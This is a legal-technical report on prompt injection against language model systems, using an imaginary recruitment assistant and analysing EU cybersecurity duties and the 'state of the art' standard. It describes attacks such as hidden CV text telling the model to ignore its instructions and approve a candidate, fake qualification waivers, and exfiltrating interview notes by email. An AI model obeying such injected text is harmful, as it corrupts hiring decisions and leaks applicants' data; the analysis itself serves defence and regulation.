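# What "state of the art" cybersecurity obligations could mean for language model systems

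## What is prompt injection, and why is it hard to regulate?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker gets the model to read text containing instructions, and the model follows them instead of doing the task its developers set. The text can be a chat message, a web page, an email or a job application. Defences are only partial, yet EU law requires the companies behind many of these systems to secure them to a level that depends on the "state of the art". That duty is awkward to comply with, largely because of how the software works.

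### What the model receives

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next given all the tokens so far, adds it to the text, and repeats.

A model by itself only produces text. A *language model system* is a product that combines a model with its prompts (text instructions), data sources, tools, filters and permissions. An *agent* is a language model system that can take actions through its tools, such as sending email or changing records. To send an email, the model produces a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out if the permissions allow.

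The example throughout is an imaginary recruitment assistant. Applicants upload their CVs to an employer's careers page. The assistant reads each CV, compares it with the job description and returns a score from 0 to 100 with a few lines of reasons. It can look up records in the employer's recruitment database, including other people's applications and interview notes. It can also send email from the recruiting team's address, which makes it an agent.

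To score a CV, the assistant's software joins the developers' instructions, the employer's job description and the text extracted from the applicant's file into one sequence of tokens for the model. The last piece comes from a stranger with a strong interest in the result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces prompt injection to how current models work. They only predict the next token, so they enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers can put tags around the CV, add a warning, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. The model will then usually treat the CV as material to assess, but none of these measures guarantees that it will.

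### Direct and indirect injection

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC define two forms of the attack in their draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker gives the system instructions during the interaction. For example, a recruiter might tell it to waive a qualification that only a manager may waive. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker embeds instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page. A doctored CV is an example of the indirect form. The recruiter using the system has asked for nothing unusual and may never learn that the CV contained instructions.

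The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that a line of text could make GPT-3 print a taunt when it had been prompted to translate. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, showing that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page.

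### What one CV could do

The simplest target is the score a language model gives a CV. An applicant adds a line in white type on a white background, or in a font too small to see. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the text extraction step also picks up the hidden line. In David C's illustration, that line tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

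Injected instructions can also be worded more subtly. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, planted several kinds of instruction in test CVs. One kind dictated the verdict. Another claimed that someone in authority had already waived the missing qualifications. A third told the model to accept related experience as sufficient because others would check the gaps later, which reads much like guidance an employer might give. With no protective wording in the prompt, three of the four models frequently complied, at rates of up to about 96%. Roy and colleagues also examined 93 cases in which a planted instruction or an unauthorised user's request had reversed the decision. In every case, the stated justification contained new faults, such as a missing qualification recorded as met. A recruiter who checks the assistant's reasons rather than the CV itself could easily miss the manipulation.

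Applicants do try this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden content. More than 90% of those contained no instructions, only concealed keywords or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues count these as prompt injection too, but the draft European definition requires instructions and would exclude them, as does this report. Under that narrower definition, their percentages imply roughly 140 CVs, or about seven in ten thousand. They did not test whether any of the attempts worked, so the figures do not show how many applicants got an interview this way.

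More seriously, someone who doesn't want the job could send a CV with hidden text to steal confidential data. The text could tell the assistant to search the database for the other candidates, copy their interview notes and email them to an outside address. Each of these steps uses an ability that the employer deliberately gave the assistant. Greshake and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 for personal assistants that read incoming email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

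An injected assistant could also take harmful actions, such as sending rejections to the strongest applicants, or a fraudulent link to all of them, from an address they have good reason to trust. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injected message can spread like a computer worm if an email assistant follows its instructions and sends copies to other people whose assistants do the same.

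The harm a prompt injection can do therefore depends mostly on what the system lets the model do. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. If an assistant can only score applicants, an injection can still displace an applicant by producing a wrong score. If an assistant can read a database and send messages, an injection can make it leak the data.

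### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack that works in a similar way. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases, and for years many websites built these commands by joining a fixed beginning to whatever a visitor had typed into a form. A visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by a command could make the database execute that command, for instance to delete a table of users.

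SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The developer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine then treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains. This works because the engine distinguishes instructions from data and can enforce the boundary between them.

In September 2022, Willison hoped for an equivalent to the defense against SQL injection, with instructions in one field and untrusted text in another. One of OpenAI's models already accepted input this way but was still vulnerable to injection through the second field. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to the post that named the attack, calling the two-field solution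 extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture of language models.

David C reaches a similar view. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable and that its developers should plan on that basis. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is a judgement about present technology rather than a proof. A new kind of model could overturn it, but a provider who has to ship a product this year cannot count on that.

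The available defences are all partial. A *model-level defence* is meant to stop the model from obeying injected instructions, or to catch them by filtering the model's input or output. A *system-level defence* limits what can happen if the model does obey them, through permissions, isolation or data tracking. Any risk that remains after all these measures is called *residual risk*.

### How to count attacks

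If defences against prompt injection are a matter of degree, someone has to measure how well they work. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. This rate depends on two choices about how it is measured.

One is what counts as the goal. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark for CV screening, compares each doctored CV with the same CV without the hidden text. An attack counts as successful if the model obeyed the instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict moved up to the most favourable class. A looser test might count every hidden instruction that got past a filter, even if it changed nothing.

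An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or over a series of attempts, so two very different rates could both be accurate for the same defence. Suppose an attack works in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and an attacker can make fifty against the same task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The result also depends on who is attacking. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises after failures. Many tests use a fixed list of attacks instead. Barach's benchmark is partly adaptive, because it includes instructions reworded to avoid the phrases its own filter looks for, but nobody revises them after a failed attempt. Roy and colleagues tested no adaptive attackers. This may matter less with real applicants, because Zhang and colleagues found only plain, human-readable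 instructions and none of the machine-optimised strings described in research papers. An applicant also normally gets one try and never sees the score. But someone trying to get into the employer's database could buy a copy of the same product to practise on.

### The legal vocabulary

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, states that a provider need not charge for the system or model, and that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The software company that sells the recruitment assistant is therefore a provider, and so is an employer that builds one for its own recruiters and runs it under its own name.

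The *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional setting. An employer that buys the assistant off the shelf is normally only a deployer, while one that builds its own is also its provider.

A *high-risk AI system* is one in a category that the Act subjects to binding safety requirements. Annex III (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) lists systems for recruitment, in particular those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. As an example of a high-risk system, the European Commission describes a tool that matches CVs to a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The assistant described above does at least as much as that tool.

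The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail largely to standards. A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The CEN-CENELEC document quoted earlier is a candidate to become one, but in May 2026 it was still a draft open for comment. Such standards have run late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for amending the Act.

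Under Article 40, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that follows a harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but no others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities must then show that the system does not conform. If a standard left out prompt injection, a provider could follow it fully and still gain no presumption on that point.

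### What could the duty tell a provider to do?

A legal duty has to specify conduct that an inspector or judge can check. This is easy for SQL injection, because a rule could require parameterised queries, and reading the code would mostly show whether a developer had complied. Even with that fix available, according to David C, it took a decade of compromises and data leaks before better practice spread.

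There is no obvious comparable rule for prompt injection. A rule to keep instructions and data apart would require something current models cannot guarantee. A rule to block malicious text would be hard to meet because an instruction can be rephrased in endless ways, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. A rule that no injection may ever succeed would require a result that no provider could promise while its model reads CVs from strangers. The only certain way to comply would be to keep language models out of the task, which David C recommends considering where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. As a general rule, though, this would ban a class of recruitment software that the AI Act permits and regulates.

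In the introduction to their draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is not possible and aim for "appropriate" resilience instead. This makes the duty one of degree, so applying it requires a measure of how much security is enough. Whether an attack succeeds cannot be that measure, because an instruction hidden in a CV may get past a provider that took every precaution known at the time as well as one that took none.

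## Which laws impose the duty, on whom and from when?

At least four EU laws can require a company to secure a language model system against prompt injection: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 Directive on the cybersecurity of organisations in important sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act on products with digital elements. Each sets a general level of security and does not mention prompt injection. Which laws apply to a company depends on its role, its sector and the date.

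The GDPR already applies to the recruitment assistant because CVs and interview notes are personal data. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty fits the assistant more closely but applies only from 2 December 2027.

| Provision | Operative words | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(1) | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for systems in products regulated under Annex I |
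| AI Act, Article 15(4) | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | The same | The same |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" | The same | The same |
| AI Act, Articles 8(1) and 9(5) | Account for the "generally acknowledged state of the art"; leave only acceptable residual risk | The same | The same |
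| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 25 | "appropriate technical and organisational measures", taking into account the state of the art | Controllers | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art | Controllers and processors | 25 May 2018 |
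| NIS2, Article 21 | "appropriate and proportionate" measures, taking into account the state of the art | Essential and important entities in listed sectors | 18 October 2024, through national law |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | 11 December 2027 |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

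Article 15 comes closest to describing prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret paragraph 4, on robustness, as covering unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate ones. On this reading, an odd page layout that confuses the recruitment assistant would come under paragraph 4, and a CV with hidden instructions under paragraph 5.

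Paragraph 5 begins with the general resilience requirement quoted in the table, then requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". It ends with a list of AI-specific attacks that providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for. A provider needs to detect and respond to only the attacks it has failed to prevent, so the wording implies that prevention will sometimes fail.

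Recital 76 explains the paragraph. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Nolte and colleagues note that recitals are not strictly binding, but that the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight. Recital 76 describes the attackers as "malicious third parties" and says they may attack through the surrounding IT infrastructure as well as through the training data or the model.

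Two other articles indicate how far a provider must go. Under Article 8(1), compliance must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI and related technologies. Under Article 9(5), the provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be one the provider judges acceptable. A leak of applicants' interview notes would count as such a risk because privacy is a fundamental right, but a leak of the employer's pricing plans probably would not.

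These duties fall on the provider. An employer that only deploys the assistant has a lighter duty under Article 26(1). It must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find this lighter duty worrying for agents, whose behaviour depends heavily on the tools and permissions the deployer grants.

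Some employers may paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using the specialist product. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 on when such a system counts as high-risk. To avoid that classification, its provider would have to explicitly exclude high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms would not be enough if the other material indicated that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

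The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "digital omnibus" amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026. The rules for recruitment systems and other Annex III uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the amendment gave providers of these systems another sixteen months.

Some products will be exempt for longer. According to recital 39 of the amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the rules apply may keep selling that type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, this grace period ends and all the high-risk requirements apply. A company that starts selling a recruitment assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting Article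 15. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer one counts as a significant change.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The company that sells the assistant probably gets its language model from another developer. If that model is among the most capable, its developer has separate duties under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. *Article 113*, an online copy of the amended provision on dates, shows that these duties have applied since August 2025. The article on fines for such developers took effect a year later.

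Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 lists threats such as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the "circumvention of safety measures". Nolte and colleagues connect the last of these to *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request so that it gets past the model's safety restrictions.

Prompt injection only partly overlaps with jailbreaking. A hidden line that tells the assistant to email notes to an outside address need not bypass any safety restriction in the model, because emailing notes is an ordinary task. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice for these models also treats Article 55(1)(d) mainly as a duty to stop others from copying or stealing the model. Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing with tools that reflect the state of the art, but the testing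 is meant to find systemic risks, which do not include a manipulated job application.

The assistant's provider therefore cannot rely on Article 55 to ensure that its model resists injection. Article 25(4), which the 2026 amendment reworded, may help more. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A provider could use this article to ask what the supplier knows about how often the model follows injected instructions. However, the article is part of the high-risk rules, so it starts to apply only when they do.

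### The GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The GDPR assigns duties according to a party's role in handling personal data. A *controller* decides why and how to process the data, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. The employer is the controller of its applicants' data, and the software company is a processor if it hosts the assistant. Article 32 requires both to secure the data. Article 25 also requires the controller, but not the processor, to build data protection into the processing from the design stage. A company that sells a program for employers to run on their own computers is normally neither a controller nor a processor of that data, so the GDPR affects it mainly through what its customers demand.

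Article 32 of the GDPR lists unauthorised disclosure of personal data among the risks to assess, whoever causes it. This clearly covers stolen interview notes and less obviously covers text in a CV that inflates the applicant's score, though the article also requires the integrity and resilience of the systems that process the data.

NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass them, and several were late. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, lists the sectors in NIS2's first annex, which include energy, transport, banking, health, digital infrastructure and public administration. Most organisations the directive covers are medium-sized or larger. A hospital group that uses the assistant could come under NIS2 as a healthcare provider, and the software company could come under it as a cloud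 service provider. Ludvigsen adds that suppliers outside the listed sectors should prepare too, because customers within them will pass on the requirements by contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of software and hardware products that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, according to Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*, a reprint of its final provisions, but the reporting duties in Article 14 and some rules on assessment bodies apply earlier. The assistant would fall under the Act if the company sold it as installable software. If customers only reach it through a web browser, it may well fall outside, because the Act covers remote processing mainly as part of a product.

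Several requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act bear on prompt injection. Manufacturers must limit the ways an attacker can reach a product and reduce the impact of incidents. They must also put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a language model's tendency to obey injected text is such a vulnerability, the last requirement, read literally, would rule out any product that lets a current model read text from strangers. The Annex applies the requirement only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, but it is unclear how much room this leaves manufacturers.

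A product can be subject to both Acts, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act deals with the overlap. A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements in Annex I of that Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act so that providers do not overlook it. The rule does not cover the accuracy and robustness requirements, and it applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. A declaration based on encryption and password checks alone would not establish compliance with regard to prompt injection.

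### How strict is "appropriate"?

Ludvigsen reads the word "appropriate" in Article 15(1) as setting a weaker standard than "state of the art". He calls the wording a surprising choice that does not align with the Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2. He makes the point in passing, in a paper mostly about using language models to build and run security systems. The AI Act gives his reading some support. Article 4a, which lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias, requires "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", and the legislators could have used the same standard in Article 15 but did not.

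His comparison with the other two laws is less convincing. Article 21 of NIS2 requires organisations to take the state of the art into account, along with relevant standards and cost, to reach a level of security appropriate to the risks. The basic requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act is also an "appropriate" level, and Annex I refers to the state of the art on the narrower matter of encrypting data. Article 32 of the GDPR works like Article 21 of NIS2. All of these laws require an appropriate level of security, and the state of the art at most helps to determine that level.

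Nolte and colleagues find the same structure in the AI Act. They argue that the appropriate level of cybersecurity under Article 15 depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, because Article 8(1) requires providers to take both into account. This is the better reading, since Article 8 governs how providers comply with all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. This reading also suggests that the AI Act may be stricter than the GDPR and NIS2 in one respect, because they mention the cost of implementation as a factor and Article 8(1) does not.

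Nolte and colleagues also note that high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. They infer that the standard for cybersecurity is slightly lower, and suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own system's errors than over outsiders' actions. They add that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each defence.

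The distinction has odd results for prompt injection. Suppose an applicant is a security researcher whose CV quotes a typical injection as an example of her work, and the assistant obeys it. She meant no harm, so this is a robustness failure and the stricter standard applies. If another applicant hides the same sentence in white type, the looser standard applies, even though the weakness in the model is identical. Article 9(5) narrows the gap, because its duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible covers both cases, and in practice the same defences would have to deal with both.

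Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity protection and Article 15 an "appropriate" level, but this difference in wording is a poor basis for two levels of security. Recital 115 uses both words in the same sentence, as if they were interchangeable. The German, French, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use one word in both articles (*angemessen*, *approprié*, *adecuado* and *adeguato*), and all official versions of an EU law have equal force. Nolte and colleagues observe, however, that in everyday English something adequate is good enough, while something appropriate suits a particular situation. Legislators might also have had a reason to require less of general-purpose models, whose many uses make their risks hard to identify. Nolte and colleagues consider the question open and want technical standards to resolve it.

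The 2026 amendment offers one more hint, as it clearly does not set a low standard for "adequate" safeguards under a different duty. It bans AI systems that readily produce intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under its recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways.

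### Does Article 15(5) cover prompt injection?

The general requirement in Article 15(5) almost certainly covers the doctored CV. The applicant belongs to neither the software company nor the employer. The employer has authorised applicants to upload a CV, but not to decide their own scores. The hidden text exploits a weakness in the system to change its output.

The attack is harder to place in the list of AI-specific threats at the end of the paragraph, which covers data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Poisoning is not relevant, because it corrupts a model or its training data before use. Adversarial examples seem more promising. Nolte and colleagues describe them as ordinary samples that an attacker has modified, often imperceptibly, to change the model's output. The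 doctored CV fits this description well if the aim is a higher score.

Data theft fits less well. When the assistant emails interview notes to a stranger, it is following an instruction from the wrong person rather than misjudging a CV, so this is a "mistake" only in a broad sense. Nolte and colleagues note that in machine learning "confidentiality attacks" usually means extracting information about the model or its training data, but the interview notes are in a separate database.

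The remaining term, "model flaws", has no established meaning in machine learning. If it referred only to programming errors, it would exclude prompt injection, which works on a model that is functioning normally. Nolte and colleagues prefer to read it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. They propose that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when a system with fixed, human-written rules replaced the AI model. A program that only counts keywords would not follow hidden instructions, so hidden instructions exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. Hidden keywords do not, because they would fool the simpler program too.

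The list is not exhaustive, so a provider could not defend itself merely by showing that prompt injection is missing from it. The poor fit still matters because the list is the most concrete guidance in the article and includes nothing specific to this attack. Ludvigsen notes that several of the listed attacks are themselves hard technical problems, and that it is unknown how providers will comply.

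It is also unclear whether a system's own user can be an "unauthorised third party". Take a recruiter who uses direct prompt injection to get the assistant to waive a qualification. On a narrow reading, a third party is someone other than the provider, the deployer and the deployer's staff, so the recruiter is not one. On a broader reading, a person is unauthorised if they lacked permission for the particular act. This would cover the recruiter, who is allowed to use the assistant but not to waive qualifications.

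The narrow reading is closer to the text, because "third parties" must add something to "unauthorised". The broader reading has some support among commentators. Nolte and colleagues class jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter, and the person attempting a jailbreak is usually the user. Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 15 as covering both users and third parties who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards. To show why this matters, they begin with an AI agent that Anthropic used to run an office vending machine. Employees, who were its ordinary customers, talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

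Neither paper argues the point directly, and it seems to be unsettled. A provider would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because other provisions cover many of the same cases. Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, including what staff are likely to try. If the recruiter's trick exposes personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR applies whether or not the recruiter is a third party.

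Gardhouse and colleagues' broader complaint is that the list suits agents badly. They accept that Article 15 is wide enough to address many kinds of manipulation, but the list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. An attacker who hijacks an agent can have it carry out a plan over time or combine steps that each look harmless, as in the theft of interview notes. A provider that worked through the list item by item might test whether a CV can distort a score but not whether it can set off that theft. The general requirement does cover the theft, since the attacker has altered the system's "use", so the criticism is stronger as a point about guidance than about legal scope.

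### System or model

Article 15 regulates AI systems, and a language model is only one component of a system. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore interprets the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the system as a whole and not directly to its parts. On this reading, a system could comply even though methods for securing AI models have limitations, as long as measures elsewhere in the system effectively reduced the risks. The provider would have to start with a security risk assessment based on the system's design.

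The Centre was analysing the Commission's proposal, not the final Act, but the adopted Article 15 still refers to systems. Nolte and colleagues give more weight to the components. They argue that because Article 15(5) mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. The two readings are compatible if each component must be assessed but need not pass on its own. A provider would then have to test how easily injected text can direct its model, but could compensate for a poor result elsewhere in the system.

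The recruitment assistant's provider can stop it from opening other applicants' records while it reads a CV, or from sending email without a recruiter's approval. Either restriction makes the interview notes much safer from theft, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction. The score is harder to protect this way, because the assistant's purpose is to have the model judge a stranger's text. The Joint Research Centre warned that measures outside the model may not always be enough, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply.

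## What does "state of the art" mean as a legal standard?

None of the laws that tie security to the state of the art defines the phrase for IT security. German lawyers, who have worked with the term since the 1970s, usually take it to mean the most effective protection a company can buy or build from what is on the market, even if most of its competitors do not use it yet. This standard is lower than what the phrase suggests in everyday English, the most advanced thing anyone has built, which would be a lot to demand of every company that sells, for example, recruitment software.

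Legislators leave "state of the art" open on purpose. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity authority, explains that technology develops faster than legislation, so it is more practical for a law to refer to the state of the art than to set technical requirements. A list of compulsory measures drawn up for the GDPR in 2016 would have omitted defences against prompt injection, which had no name until 2022. But a company cannot look up what it has to do. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, notes that a court or authority may have to enter into disputes between technicians to decide whether a measure was good enough.

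### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

The usual starting point is *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a nuclear reactor. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and a challenge to the permit raised the question of whether the legislature could leave so much undefined. The Court held that it could, and in its reasons distinguished three levels of technology that a law can require.

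| Level | Evidence that places a measure there | Must it be on the market? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners accept it, and it has stood the test of practice | Yes |
| State of the art | It is among the most effective measures available, and its practical suitability appears assured | Yes |
| State of science and technology | The latest scientific findings support it | No |

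At the lowest level, Schmitz explains, a measure need not be the best available, as long as the prevailing opinion among practitioners accepts it. Published technical standards help to prove that acceptance because German law presumes that they describe generally accepted rules, though anyone can rebut the presumption. *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, cites a 1998 Federal Supreme Court ruling that standards may lag behind accepted practice.

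The official explanation of Germany's IT Security Act, quoted by the BSI, describes the middle level, state of the art, as a level of development of "advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation". The practical suitability of a measure must appear assured at that level, but this does not depend on majority opinion. Evidence can come from national and international standards or from comparable measures that have worked in practice. A company may also use a different measure if it protects equally well.

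KAN describes the highest level as what is technically feasible at present, while Schmitz says it covers the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can put it into practice. Schmitz's account is closer to the Court's reasoning that the authorities must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but nobody can yet build it. Under such a rule, the recruitment assistant would be illegal if researchers agreed that it needed a reliable separation between instructions and data, because no current language model provides one. At the middle level, the lack of this technology would not by itself keep the product off the market.

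### Does the German test work for EU law?

Schmitz argues that the test can be applied to IT security because it is not specific to nuclear power or any other technology. It also suits the phrase "state of the art", which legislators chose because technology changes.

The GDPR lists the cost of implementation as a separate factor beside the state of the art. Schmitz infers that the state of the art must be an objective criterion, so whether a measure is "available" depends on what the market offers and not on whether a particular company can afford and operate it. Cost instead affects proportionality, the balance between the burden of a measure and the risk it reduces.

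On this view, the state of the art is the same for a five-person start-up selling a recruitment assistant as for a multinational. The start-up may argue that a measure costs too much for the risk involved, but its lack of money does not stop the measure from being state of the art. A defence that a model developer keeps for its own products would not count for either company, because neither can obtain it. Schmitz also mentions the borderline case of a tool that a single vendor offers to its competitors only on abusive terms. Such a tool may not be available in the strict sense.

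A weakness in her argument is that a German constitutional ruling does not bind the EU's Court of Justice. That court normally gives terms in EU law a meaning of their own and compares the language versions. The German text of Article 32 of the GDPR uses *Stand der Technik*, the name of the middle level in *Kalkar*. The French text uses *état des connaissances*, or "state of knowledge", which sounds more like the top level. But both versions also list cost, which would fit badly with a duty to follow the newest research regardless of whether it works in a product. The middle level remains the more plausible reading of the GDPR, but it is an interpretation, not settled law.

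The AI Act is harder to fit into her scheme, because Article 8(1) does not mention cost. A provider that wanted to rely on cost would have to argue that "appropriate" in Article 15, or "state of the art" itself, takes cost into account.

### How a measure moves between levels

A measure's level changes over time. The German IT security association TeleTrusT publishes a guideline on the state of the art in cooperation with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its English edition (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical life cycle. A measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when it enters the market, and turns into a generally accepted rule as more companies adopt it and standards describe it. If experts stop regarding it as effective, for example because attackers have compromised it, companies should no longer use it, even if it is still on sale.

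A company can therefore fall below the state of the art without changing anything, so Bartels and colleagues do not consider it enough to evaluate a measure once and then install updates. The company must regularly compare what it uses with the alternatives on the market. Article 25 of the GDPR explicitly requires controllers to take account of the state of the art both when they decide how to process data and while they process it.

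The move from research to state of the art is supposed to be the easy one to put a date on. Bartels and colleagues place it at market maturity, "or at least" market launch. The difference matters a great deal for injection defences. If launch were enough, a new filter would be state of the art on the day it went on sale, before anyone outside the company selling it had attacked it. The official German definition is stricter because it requires practical suitability to appear assured. It is also the safer guide, and Bartels and colleagues themselves include successful testing in practice among their criteria for evaluating a product.

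### TeleTrusT's rating method

Bartels and colleagues rate a technical measure on two scales, one for recognition by experts and one for proof in practice. The person who proposes the measure fills in a template with several questions on each scale and must justify every answer. Each question has three possible answers, which correspond roughly to the three *Kalkar* levels. IT security experts then assess the proposal anonymously on an online platform. A panel discusses the results and either accepts the proposal or returns it with reasons.

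The answers are scored, and the average scores determine the measure's position on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how well proven the measure is in practice, and the vertical axis shows how widely experts recognise it. Research that has not reached the market is on the left, however highly experts rate it. Established measures are at the top right, and the state of the art is between these two groups. Measures that experts hardly recognise, or no longer recognise, are at the bottom.

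UNINET, an Austrian consultancy that belongs to the task force, gives examples in its slides *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025). It classes multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, as state of the art. In a made-up example, it classes post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, as not yet state of the art.

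The method gives a company a documented way to compare measures, but it has a serious gap for prompt injection. Bartels and colleagues assume that each measure is suitable for its purpose and do not check this in individual cases. That is reasonable for disk encryption, which nobody seriously doubts can keep a thief from reading a stolen laptop. But the main dispute about an injection filter is whether it works. A filter could score well because many companies use it and experts recommend it, even though a patient attacker would get past it. The method also leaves out cost, which Bartels and colleagues say has to be judged case by case.

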